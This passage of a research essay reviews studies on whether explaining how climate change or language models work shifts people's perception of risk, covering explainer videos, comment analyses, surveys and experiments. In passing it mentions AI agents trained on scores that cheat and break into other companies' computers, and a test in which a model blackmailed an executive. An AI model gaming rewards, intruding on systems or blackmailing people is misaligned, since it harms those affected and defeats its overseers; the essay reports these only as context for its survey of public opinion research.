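Research on climate change provides the best-known evidence that a mechanical explanation can make people take a danger more seriously. Ranney and Clark, in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016), began by surveying 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego. Of these, 80% accepted that global warming was happening, but only 12% mentioned gases that trap heat when they tried to explain it. Nobody gave the central part of the explanation, which goes like this:

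1. Energy reaches Earth from the sun largely as visible light.
2. Earth absorbs it and gives off energy as infrared light.
3. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so the energy takes longer to escape.
4. When people add more of these gases, it takes longer still, and the planet warms.

Ranney and Clark tested a 400-word explanation of how global warming works, which takes less than two minutes to read. In an online experiment with 80 students at the University of California, Berkeley, scores for knowledge of the mechanism rose from 3.8 to 6.5 out of 9. Acceptance of global warming, on a scale from 1 to 9, rose from 6.20 to 6.54 and was still 6.44 about four days later. Among 38 Mechanical Turk workers, acceptance rose from 6.3 to 6.6. High-school students who had 45 minutes of lessons still showed gains 34 days later.

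These changes are about a third of a point. Most come from comparing the same people before and after reading, so some readers may have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for. Ranney and Clark checked for this by having some participants skip the first questionnaire, and concluded that it wasn't the cause.

The Berkeley students also rightly felt better informed afterwards, rating their own knowledge 5.6 out of 9, up from 4.5. In another experiment, people guessed seven climate statistics and then saw the true figures. They too became more accepting of global warming, but their confidence in their own knowledge fell from 5.2 to 4.2. So people can become more convinced of a danger while feeling either more or less knowledgeable about it.

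The researchers' choice of information also mattered. Ranney and Clark showed 104 students cherry-picked figures like those that groups use to play down global warming, such as Earth's slight cooling between 1940 and 1975, and the students' acceptance of global warming fell. A video about language models can mislead similarly without any false statements, for instance by describing a base model and leaving out everything developers did to it later.

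Later studies co-authored by Ranney had mixed results. *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts* (Taube, Ranney and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 178 mostly German-speaking participants to read the 400-word text, a simpler version based on the image of a greenhouse, or an unrelated text. Those who read the 400-word text scored 4.57 out of 9 on knowledge of the mechanism, against 2.17 for those who read the unrelated text. The two groups' acceptance of human-caused climate change was almost the same, at 7.00 and 6.97 respectively.

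Taube and colleagues then tested videos, which are closer to AI explainers. Of 219 participants, some watched a four-minute video on the mechanism of global warming, some watched a video about the consequences of climate change in Germany and Bangladesh, and some watched nothing. Acceptance rose by 0.20 points after the mechanism video, 0.21 after the consequences video and 0.03 without a video. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. The consequences video taught people almost nothing about the mechanism, so they evidently didn't need to understand it to become slightly more convinced. But both videos conveyed that people are causing global warming, and some viewers may have agreed only out of politeness.

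Rotman, Weber and Perkins (2020) found the opposite in three experiments, in which explaining the mechanism changed beliefs about global warming more than describing the consequences did, particularly among conservatives. Taube and colleagues recruited through social networks and mailing lists, and their participants mostly accepted human-caused climate change already, so there may have been fewer doubters to persuade. This is only a guess, since the materials also differed.

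### Information that divides an audience

The same information can lead some people to see more risk and others less, and an average can hide both changes. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues including Slovic showed how this can happen in a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Most of the more than 1,800 American participants knew little or nothing about it. Those given no further information had similar views of its risks and benefits, whatever their cultural outlook. Others read a short, balanced account of both. Among them, people who favoured individual freedom and traditional authority became more inclined to see benefits, while people who favoured equality and collective action became more inclined to see risks.

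Kahan and co-authors reported a related pattern for climate change in 2012, based on a survey of about 1,500 Americans. People with greater scientific literacy and skill with numbers weren't more concerned about climate change overall, but their concern differed more by cultural group. Kahan interprets this as people using their knowledge to defend the view that fits their group. If the same is true of AI, researchers could find no overall link between AI literacy and worry even if greater literacy goes with much more worry in some groups and much less in others.

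The 2012 study was a survey, so it can't show that teaching people science polarized them. Ranney and Clark also object that it measured general scientific knowledge, and that someone can know how antibiotics work without knowing how greenhouse gases warm the planet. In their own experiment with Mechanical Turk workers, acceptance of global warming rose about as much among conservatives as among liberals, although with 38 people they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Taube and colleagues found no sign that the explanation worked better on people who already cared about the environment. In the experiments by Rotman and colleagues, the effect was larger among conservatives, which would have narrowed the political divide.

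There isn't much evidence that explaining a mechanism polarises people. The nanotechnology text listed possible benefits and risks, which gave each group something to pick out. Karpathy's lectures resemble that text more than Sanderson's animation does, because Karpathy covers both what the models can do and how they go wrong.

People can also end up divided because they choose different things to watch. When Taube and colleagues let 269 Americans choose a climate video of one to five minutes, or no video, people with stronger environmental attitudes tended to choose longer ones. Someone already interested in how AI works is likewise more likely to watch a three-and-a-half-hour video about it, so viewers and non-viewers may have differed before the video started.

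### Whether the explanation contains the hazard

The greenhouse explanation describes how human activity warms the planet, and that warming causes the harm. Ranney and Clark argue that someone who understands the explanation and still denies the problem has to find a flaw in one of the steps, offer another mechanism, or show that the effect is too small to matter.

Nothing comparable happens at the end of an explanation of next-token prediction, where the program draws a word and starts again. A viewer can accept all of this and still believe either that AI will destroy humanity or that it is a toy. To understand AI risk, the viewer needs further facts. Developers train models to earn high scores, and a model can find ways of earning them that nobody intended. Other software carries out the commands a model writes. Nobody can read a model's aims from its parameters. A video could explain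 these facts as mechanically as it explains softmax, and they would explain much of the attack on Hugging Face.

These predictions about AI are inferred from research on other subjects. A video that stops at next-token prediction should change the average viewer's perception of AI risk very little, though individual viewers' perceptions may still change, depending on their prior beliefs and any conclusions the narrator draws for them. A video that also shows how rewarding high scores can produce an agent that cheats and breaks into other companies' computers should raise concern more. Taube and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that explaining the mechanism would cause the increase, since a video that described the break-in without mentioning training might worry people just as much.

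## The reasons people give in comment sections and surveys

Some people who think the danger from AI is exaggerated cite how the models work as a reason, whether in comments, their own videos or survey answers. But in a 2023 survey that counted Americans' reasons, a far more common reason was that other problems mattered more.

Dave, a science YouTuber who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, says one of the most common replies he hears is that AI is "just fancy autocomplete". He raises this in *Superintelligent AI*, a 2026 video interview with Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to ban AI much smarter than people. Miotti answers that this was a fair point about early models, but companies now train systems to pursue long-term goals and use computers. He also says he almost never meets anyone who expects AI much smarter than people to exist and thinks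 it would be harmless. He says his critics mostly doubt that anyone can build it, or think that preventing it shouldn't be the priority now. If he is right, people who say "autocomplete" are mainly expressing a belief about what AI will be able to do.

In the same conversation, Dave reacts as the opacity claim predicts. When Miotti says that developers don't know exactly why their models do what they do, Dave says this makes him feel a little better about his own ignorance but also worse, because "if nobody knows then we're really in danger". But he already took the risk seriously, and he was listening to a campaigner rather than learning about matrices.

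### The SciShow episode and its critics

In late 2025 the educational YouTube channel SciShow released "We've Lost Control of AI", presented by Hank Green and sponsored by ControlAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that it had 1.8 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views combined in 2025 and 2026. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes a range of opinions seriously.

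According to notes in *Zebras all the way down*, a critic's unfinished essay, the episode brings up opacity when Green describes computer code that can mimic a person's agency "without us really knowing how", like a black box. The critic objects mainly to Green's sources, which the essay says all come from Anthropic, ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose message happens to suit big technology companies.

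Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, responded with two videos. According to freeCodeCamp's *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing*, he has been a developer for over 37 years, at companies including Amazon and IBM. In *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, Brown disputes a comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project, and argues that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms. In *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, he extends the criticism to two other science channels, Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill.

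Brown lists 3Blue1Brown's series on language models among the sources for the second video without explaining why, and none of his chapter titles refers to how the models work. His chapter on whether AI could be lethal lasts about two and a half minutes, while the one on who is behind the warnings lasts nearly six. The listing is therefore weak evidence that the animations influenced him. Brown is an experienced developer and may be recommending them to viewers who want to learn more.

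Brown evidently does think that knowing how the models work is a reason to reject some fears about them. Elsewhere on his list and channel, he links to Amodei's essay on interpretability, which he describes as claiming that "we don't understand how AI works", and to a video that he says refutes it. An older video of his is titled "ChatGPT is too basic to 'scheme' or 'cheat'".

Like Newport, Brown rejects the extinction scenarios but worries about other harms from AI. In the subtitle of his second rebuttal, he predicts that there will be no Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but that human greed will do worse damage. His sources cover disinformation, unemployment, police surveillance and lawsuits over suicides linked to chatbots. He calls it a myth that people can't stop or regulate AI. He doesn't consider the models useless, since he titled another video "ChatGPT-O1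 Changes Programming as a Profession. I really hated saying that."

Some people who shared his videos cared more about funding. On a forum critical of AI hype, a user called corbin posted the second rebuttal as a "straightforward dismantling of AI fearmongering" and then wrote about looking into who had paid for the videos it criticises. The suspicion has some basis. ControlAI provided sponsorship, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit worried about extinction, has funded 30 projects to produce content on AI safety. Such funding is a reason to check what the videos claim, but it has nothing to do with next-token prediction.

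### An argument about whether anyone understands the models

In a forum thread about Brown's first rebuttal, people make both claims about explaining the mechanics, though they are mostly arguing about hype. The commenter with the most votes, 74 on one copy of the thread, says even the most advanced language model could never become a general intelligence, because "That is just not how they work", and compares the idea to a car getting into space by spinning its wheels fast enough. This is close to the reasoning we would expect if the dismissal claim were true, but the commenter doesn't explain how the models do work, and discusses what they could become without mentioning danger.

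Another user complains that Brown seems certain AI won't progress, and adds that "We have no idea how it works". Someone replies angrily that transformers, the type of network behind these chatbots, are well understood and documented, and that anyone can learn how they work from free resources online. This person says AI is "just software" and that calling it a mystery is like saying nobody knows how the weather works.

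The first user then narrows the claim, saying that people know how each part works, which is "just basic math", but can't trace why a trillion parts together turn a request for a penguin into a picture of a penguin and not a polar bear. The replier begins with "Okay, but who cares?" and argues that physicists understand temperature and pressure even though nobody can track every air molecule in a room.

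By this point the two agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether knowing the parts counts as understanding AI, which documentation can't settle.

One of the two main opponents calls the models well understood, thinks that talk of mystery feeds a hype cycle that will make people's lives worse, and therefore wants the public to learn more about AI. The other calls the models mysterious and finds the next ten years frightening, but the example they give is "AI slop", the low-quality generated material filling the internet. Neither says that AI is safe because people understand it, or that it will escape control because they don't.

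### What larger counts of comments and videos found

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of the comments on 3Blue1Brown's or Karpathy's videos. Researchers have counted comments about AI more generally, but none of their counts has a separate category for "just autocomplete".

Mahmoud, Kumar and Spyropoulou (2025), in *Identifying the Public's Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence*, studied comments on 44 popular YouTube videos from between December 2022 and February 2024. The videos were mostly news reports, interviews, panel discussions and educational material from established outlets. After removing duplicates, comments in other languages and very short comments, the researchers had 21,817 left, which they sorted into six themes:

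- jobs and the economy
- AI's potential to solve major problems
- its lack of creativity, emotion and soul
- misinformation
- a threat to humanity's existence
- surveillance and loss of privacy

People who think a chatbot is just autocomplete probably fit best under the third theme, alongside people who think only a biological brain could be truly intelligent. One commenter under that theme writes that neural networks are "interpolative of human creativity", which is fairly close to the parrot metaphor.

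The researchers' data cleaning would also have removed many such comments. They deleted any comment shorter than 50 characters, and "It's just fancy autocomplete" has 28. This last stage of cleaning cut about 10,200 of the remaining 32,021 comments, or nearly a third. Mahmoud and colleagues later dropped another 939 because they overlapped several themes. A comment arguing that AI has no emotions and therefore won't wipe anyone out could be one of these, since it touches on both the third and fifth themes. Such a comment would show someone reasoning from what the model is to how dangerous it is.

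Some of the quoted comments go against the dismissal claim. One person writes, "Scary stuff. No emotions or truth, just information." Another compares AI to a psychopath, who imitates emotions without having any. Both commenters find AI more disturbing because they think it has no feelings. A third points out that training includes no standard of truth, so ChatGPT has no way to understand what "truth" means. The researchers classify this argument about how the model works as a concern about misinformation.

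A classifier rated 70% of the comments negative and 28% positive. Fear was the main emotion in only 8.81% of comments, compared with 22.85% for anger, so a negative rating doesn't necessarily indicate fear of AI. A comment calling the warnings about AI idiotic would presumably also be rated negative.

*Why do people hate AI*, an anonymous analysis of 19,933 comments under 20 popular videos critical of AI, is less careful but has a similar gap. It classifies 49.3% of the comments as general anxiety or scepticism and 14.1% as jokes and unclear remarks. A quip about autocomplete could have been placed in either group. Among the more specific complaints, the largest group was about human meaning, authenticity and the loss of skills.

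*Memes > Doom* covers about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos about AI from 2026, with more than two billion views in total. It doesn't analyse the comments on them. Language models classified each video as broadly adopting or resisting AI, and adopting videos outnumbered resisting ones by about three to one. Weighted by views, 22% of the resisting videos were about the theft of creative work and 8% were about existential risk. One reader pointed out under the article that a video with two million views would still count as adoption even if its comment section were full of people calling it slop.

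The study also provides little evidence about explainers. Its sample came from video searches using keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI, so it may well have missed a neutral lesson on matrix multiplication. Its education category covers people using AI to learn other things, such as guitar riffs.

Reassuring videos about AI are older than ChatGPT. Schwarz and Unselt (2024), in *Rage against the machine?*, looked at YouTube videos from 2018 and found that most presented AI either in a balanced way or as no threat. So a viewer who dismissed AI risk in 2018 had plenty of reassuring videos to draw on, even without an explanation of next-token prediction.

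### Why some Americans rejected a warning about extinction

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI researchers and company heads, that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. That year the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why, and reported the answers in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Two researchers sorted the explanations of the 31.2% who disagreed, about 340 people.

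| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11.2% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 7.3% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 6.7% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 0.9% |

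The last column multiplies each share by 31.2%. For incapacity, 0.05 × 0.312 is 0.0156, or about 1.6% of everyone surveyed, which is roughly 17 people. An answer could count towards several reasons, so the column totals aren't meaningful.

People who called AI incapable usually said it wasn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough. One wrote that AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because it doesn't "experience actual emotion". This comment combines the second and third premises of the text-predictor argument without mentioning text prediction.

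The 1.6% figure probably leaves out some people who were thinking of how the models work, because similar answers appear under other headings. One person who thought AI wasn't a threat yet wrote that "currently it's just taking information and rewriting it". Others cited control, with answers such as "It will only do as programed". Together, the people who cited control or incapacity make up at most 4.3% of the sample, and some of them meant that governments would regulate AI.

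About 30 people in the survey cited control and about 17 cited incapacity. An accurate explainer would contradict many of the answers about control, because no person sets a model's parameters, but it would not contradict the belief that AI can't be dangerous without emotions. Both groups are too small to predict how a wider audience would respond.

The wording of the statement probably also affected the answers. It compares AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and many people replied that those are worse. Rethink Priorities notes that some of these people might still support action on AI. Opinions may also have changed since 2023, when chatbots were new to most people and no group of AI agents had broken into another company. The sample came from an online panel and wasn't weighted to match the population. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities had found that 59% of Americans agreed with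 the statement and 26% disagreed.

### Why comments can't show what a video did

People choose what to watch and whether to comment on it. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), an analysis of YouTube videos, found that videos full of specialised technical detail tend to attract viewers who already know a lot about AI. Unusually calm or worried comments below a lecture on transformers may therefore come from people who had felt that way for years before watching it.

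A video can seem to have changed people's opinions when it hasn't, because some viewers are more likely to comment than others. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video that changes nobody's mind, and 300 of them dismiss AI risk. If 5% of those 300 and 1% of the other 700 comment, the video gets 15 dismissive comments and 7 others. About two-thirds of the comments are then dismissive, although only 30% of the viewers are.

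A video's title also affects who watches it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, told an audience that one of his videos had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. The same video could draw quite different comments under each title, because different people would click on it.

Votes and ranking then determine which comments most people see. On one copy of the thread about Brown's rebuttal, the reply that transformers are well understood had 23 votes for and 1 against. The more careful reply, that we know each part but not how the parts work together, had 5 for and 10 against. Sorting by votes would put the first well above the second, regardless of which was more accurate. The forum's regular members may also have had opinions in common that other people don't hold. In a post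 recommending Brown's second video, corbin described its position as "fully in line with what we normally post here".

Nobody recorded what these commenters believed before watching. YouTube shows video makers how long people watched, but not whether they changed their minds. A comment such as "I was terrified of AI until I saw this" would be better evidence because it describes a change, but the writer could misremember their earlier view or be wrong about what changed it. Rethink Priorities similarly warns that people who took its survey may not know their true reasons and may make sense of an opinion after forming it. A viewer who never found extinction plausible might start saying that AI "only predicts the next word" because they just heard the phrase in a video.

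## Experiments that test short explanations of AI

Researchers can avoid most of the problems with comment sections by assigning people to videos at random. The groups should then hold similar opinions on average beforehand, so a clear difference afterwards is probably due to the videos. Several teams have tested explanations of AI this way, mostly to measure effects on trust, belief that AI has a mind, or self-reported AI literacy. One team asked about losing control of AI, but it compared different readings about AI and had no group that read nothing. Nobody seems to have published the simplest test, which would be to teach one group how next-token prediction works, show another group something unrelated, and ask both how likely an AI catastrophe is.

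### A machine, a tool or a companion

In November 2024, Chen and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a popular explainer. They recruited 470 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and left out anyone with specialist knowledge of AI or computer science. They randomly assigned each person to watch a video presenting language models as machines, as tools or as companions, or to watch no video. Each of the four groups had just under 120 people.

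All three videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, similar opening and closing remarks, and a section on how models learn from data. The rest of each video followed one of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining something complicated: by its physical workings, by what it is for, or by treating it as having intentions. The machine and tool videos showed the model as a box labelled "LLM", while the companion video showed it as a robot.

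The narrator of the machine video first contrasts older chatbots, which followed hard-coded rules, with current models, which have learned from large amounts of text. The narrator then explains next-word prediction with the unfinished sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". A person completing it might notice that "favorite" suggests something pleasant, "to" suggests a place, and "summer" narrows down which place. The narrator says a mechanism called attention picks up clues in a similar way. The model might then choose "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains". After briefly describing training, the narrator ends by saying that people who know how the models work can use them "more safely and effectively".

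This video explains much of the same material as Sanderson's short animation, without the matrices. But the narrator never mentions post-training or agents, or that nobody can explain what most of the parameters do. If explanations that stop at next-token prediction make people dismiss AI, this video should have that effect.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how fully language models possess each of 40 mental capacities. The machine video made no reliable difference to these ratings. Only the companion video did. Its viewers gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups combined.

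Some of the ratings were too low for the machine video to reduce much. The three groups that didn't watch the companion video gave an average of only 1.62 for what Chen and colleagues call emotional capacities, which include having intentions and being self-aware. So the sample probably contained few people who thought a chatbot might wish someone harm, and a mechanical explanation seems most likely to calm people who think that. The same groups gave a higher average, 4.47, for cognitive capacities such as remembering things and doing computations, which left more room for a reduction, but the machine video didn't reliably lower those ratings either.

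Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings. Their confidence averaged 4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 among those who watched no video. This resembles the overconfidence that Scharrer and her co-authors found in readers of easy articles, although the viewers may have had good reason to feel more confident.

The machine video did affect other attitudes. People who watched it felt more positive about language models than people who watched no video (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). The video had no clear effect on trust in what the models write. The only reliable difference in trust was between the tool video (4.77) and the companion video (4.31), with the machine and no-video groups in between.

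Viewers' more positive feelings are this experiment's best support for the dismissal claim, but the support is weak. Someone can like ChatGPT more after learning how it works and still think a future AI system could escape human control. The explanation of next-word prediction also may not have caused the change, because the comparison group watched nothing. A pleasant five-minute video about a useful new technology might improve people's feelings about it even without that explanation.

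### Noticing when a chatbot contradicts itself

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and also tested what people did with a chatbot's answers. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. In one contradictory answer, Theta said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that diving was completely banned there.

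People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, almost regardless of which video they had watched. But those who had watched the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions. They agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% for all participants. The machine video therefore seems to have made people more selective rather than more distrustful in general. Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as they were wrong, so disagreeing with them more often didn't amount to catching errors.

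The new participants rated ten of the original 40 capacities, and the machine video again did not change their ratings. They rated cognitive capacities lower than the first sample had, at 5.22 compared with 5.58 for the same items. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology in the nine months between the samples. Using Theta seemed to have a similar effect on some participants. Among people who had watched the tool video, those who had already used Theta gave cognitive capacities an average of 4.79, compared with 5.33 for those who hadn't. This difference didn't appear reliably across all the groups combined, but a few minutes with an unreliable chatbot may lower people's opinion of its abilities more than an explanation of next-word prediction does.

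Neither study measured perceived AI risk, so the results can't show whether the machine video made people dismiss it. Viewers took extra care with contradictory answers, but that isn't evidence that they were concerned about AI risk.

### Lessons designed to make people more careful

Other researchers have tested longer explanations, including some that cover what happens after a model learns to predict text. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMimic, an interactive lesson in which the learner plays a language model in training. The learner first predicts missing tokens, and a wrong choice raises the displayed error. Next, the learner imitates examples of good answers. Finally, the learner compares two acceptable answers and tries to pick the one that scores higher, as a model does in reinforcement learning.

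The researchers randomly assigned people to this lesson or to an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Of the 274 people in the final sample, those who took the lesson rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 on a 7-point scale, but it fell almost as much among those who watched the history video, from 4.91 to 4.54. Without that second group, learning about next-token prediction would have seemed to reduce trust. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell in both groups because the lesson and the video each discussed AI's limitations.

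Next, an AI agent tried to persuade each participant to do one of three things: donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular reason, or book a featured hotel. The lesson reduced the agent's odds of success by 42%. If half of the comparison group had given in, for example, about 37% of the people who took the lesson would have. The result was barely statistically significant. The lesson also included examples of how language models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade people, and these may have helped more than the account of training did. Fan and colleagues didn't ask participants how frightened they were of AI or how dangerous they thought it was.

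Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested warnings about chatbots' health answers with and without an explanation of how language models work. They randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the usual line at the bottom of a chatbot's window, "AI can make mistakes". The other four read cards describing specific risks, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Two of these four also read cards explaining the features of language models that lead to such answers, for example that they generate text by probability and that this text is hard to trace to a source.

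The risk cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a 5-point scale. Adding the explanation seemed to lower it a little further, but the main statistical test fell short of significance (p = 0.071), while a second test just reached it (p = 0.046). The explanation didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Taube and colleagues' climate videos had a similar result, with people responding to the consequences without needing the mechanism explained. If the explanation of AI had any effect on trust, it lowered it, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that learning how the models work reassures people, at least when the lesson links the mechanics to something that can go wrong.

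People often feel more knowledgeable after these lessons. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) tested interactive tutorials and found that people's ratings of their own AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 after the one on language models. Ratings also rose significantly in one of the groups that didn't get the interactive version. These ratings don't measure whether people learned anything or became more or less worried.

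### Reading about language models and losing control

The most relevant figures come from an experiment designed to answer a different question. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. Between January and May 2026, they randomly assigned Americans without a background in computer science to read seven or eight pages about one of three subjects:

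- Language models. The pages came from an introductory explainer, an MIT Technology Review article about how little anyone understands the models, and OpenAI's announcement of an early reasoning model.
- Recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films on Netflix. The pages explained how these systems work and what companies use them for.
- The dangers of AI. The pages came from an overview of catastrophic risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's report on tests in which a model blackmailed an executive.

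The first two subjects each came in two versions, one with human-like language and one without. In one version, readers learned that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to any opinion Hou and colleagues measured, so the averages below combine the two versions. All scores are on 5-point scales. A higher score means people agreed more with statements about losing control of AI, or thought AI was better for society.

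| Subject of the reading | Loss of control, before | Loss of control, after | Effect on society, before | Effect on society, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (337 people) | 3.20 | 2.85 | 2.03 | 2.16 |
| Recommendation systems (381 people) | 3.19 | 2.46 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Dangers of AI (97 people) | 3.21 | 3.07 | 2.25 | 1.85 |

The statements about control were different and much stronger the second time. People first considered mild claims, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions, and later considered claims such as that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI. The apparent drop in worry about losing control within all three groups, even the one that read about catastrophe, is therefore very weak evidence that people became less worried. Comparing the groups with each other is fair, since they all saw the same statements and started with almost the same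 level of worry.

People who read about language models scored 0.38 points higher than those who read about recommendation systems and 0.22 points lower than those who read about the dangers. Hou and colleagues didn't test the 0.38-point gap for statistical significance, but their other results imply that it is around six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is evidence against a strong version of the dismissal claim. These readers learned that language models are neural networks that work with probabilities and patterns in text, yet they agreed with warnings about losing control more than people who had read about a different kind of AI did. They also thought slightly better of AI's effect on society than they had before reading. Like the viewers of the machine video, they may have come to like AI a little more, but apparently without thinking it was under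 control.

The result fits the opacity claim, but other explanations are possible. One of the three statements people rated afterwards was that AI systems "may increasingly act in ways that are not fully understood by anyone". People who had read the MIT Technology Review article had good reason to agree with this, whether or not they found it worrying. That statement alone could account for the whole gap only if they rated it more than a full point higher than the other group did, which would be a large difference on a 5-point scale but is possible. Hou and colleagues have published the individual answers, so someone could check this.

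The pages on language models also covered more than mechanics and opacity. OpenAI's announcement compared its model with PhD students on difficult problems, and some readers may have worried because the model sounded capable. The recommendation pages may also have made people less worried than usual, because it is hard to imagine losing control of the world to a system that suggests films. A group that read nothing about AI would have helped to test whether they did.

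The researchers also dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which removed about 16% of those who read about language models but only 5% of those who read about recommendation systems. The remaining readers of the harder language model pages may have been more attentive. But they had started out no more worried about losing control, so the uneven exclusions probably don't explain much of the gap.

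### A one-sentence definition and support for regulation

The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, gave people different definitions of AI and then asked whether governments should regulate it, a question Hou and colleagues didn't ask. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online surveys of 7,867 American adults, carried out between July 2022 and March 2023.

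In the first survey, some participants read that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. Others read the same sentence plus a statement that AI doesn't have awareness or consciousness as humans do. A third group read nothing. Participants then said how much they supported policies such as creating a US Department of Artificial Intelligence, or making companies halt their AI work until an independent assessment was complete. This is a reasonable test of whether calling AI mere pattern-finding weakens support for regulation, but the FrameWorks Institute published results only for the messages it recommends. Those results don't include the effect of either definition on its own.

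The researchers were mainly interested in bias, and none of their questions covered catastrophe or loss of control. Most people had also never used a chatbot when the surveys began, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022. Even a published result might therefore be a poor guide to how people would respond now.

Before the surveys, the FrameWorks Institute tested five similar definitions on 250 people. On average, these people understood AI better after reading one, and 21% said their understanding had changed. Those who read either of the two most effective definitions also put less emphasis on AI being sentient or conscious when they described it in their own words. In contrast, Chen and colleagues found that the machine video didn't change mind attribution. This may be because one of the two definitions states that AI isn't conscious, which the video's narrator never does.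 Some of the change in the FrameWorks trial may also have come from answering the questions twice, since it had no comparison group that did so without reading a definition.

A message that emphasised the people behind AI had a clearer effect. In the third survey, participants read one of two versions of a message about the teams who choose the data, design the system, check its results and put them to use. Compared with people who read nothing, they agreed about 4% and 6% less with the idea that AI doesn't need humans, although one of these results was only marginally significant. Both versions ended with a call for policies to prevent harm, so readers heard about human involvement as a reason to regulate AI, though such a message could also make people feel that AI is under control.

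### Arguing for the risk directly

A speaker who wants people to worry about AI can argue that it is dangerous. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard University about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and about 13 minutes taking audience questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report what people thought before and after.

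The survey asked how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the medians are the midpoints of those two ranges, so a few people moving up one range can raise the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. As a group, they also became somewhat more confident in their estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a 5-point scale.

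People who were new to the subject changed their minds most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate some of the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

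The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before it started, 93% of the 89 people already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. The event also had no control group, which matters because trust in AI fell in Fan and colleagues' experiment even among people who watched a history video instead of the lesson being tested. Some people at Harvard may have raised their estimates because they had just listened to the speaker for an hour and knew what he hoped they would say, though the survey was anonymous. Forty others filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced.

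Despite those limitations, the survey measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was, which Chen and colleagues did not. But Soares was arguing that AI is dangerous, so an increase after his talk doesn't show what people would conclude from an explanation of how the models work.

Campaigners have also tested which messages about AI people find most compelling. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI risk. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. The 18 messages covered six themes, none of which was how AI works. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The ranking doesn't show whether any message changed how dangerous people thought AI was.

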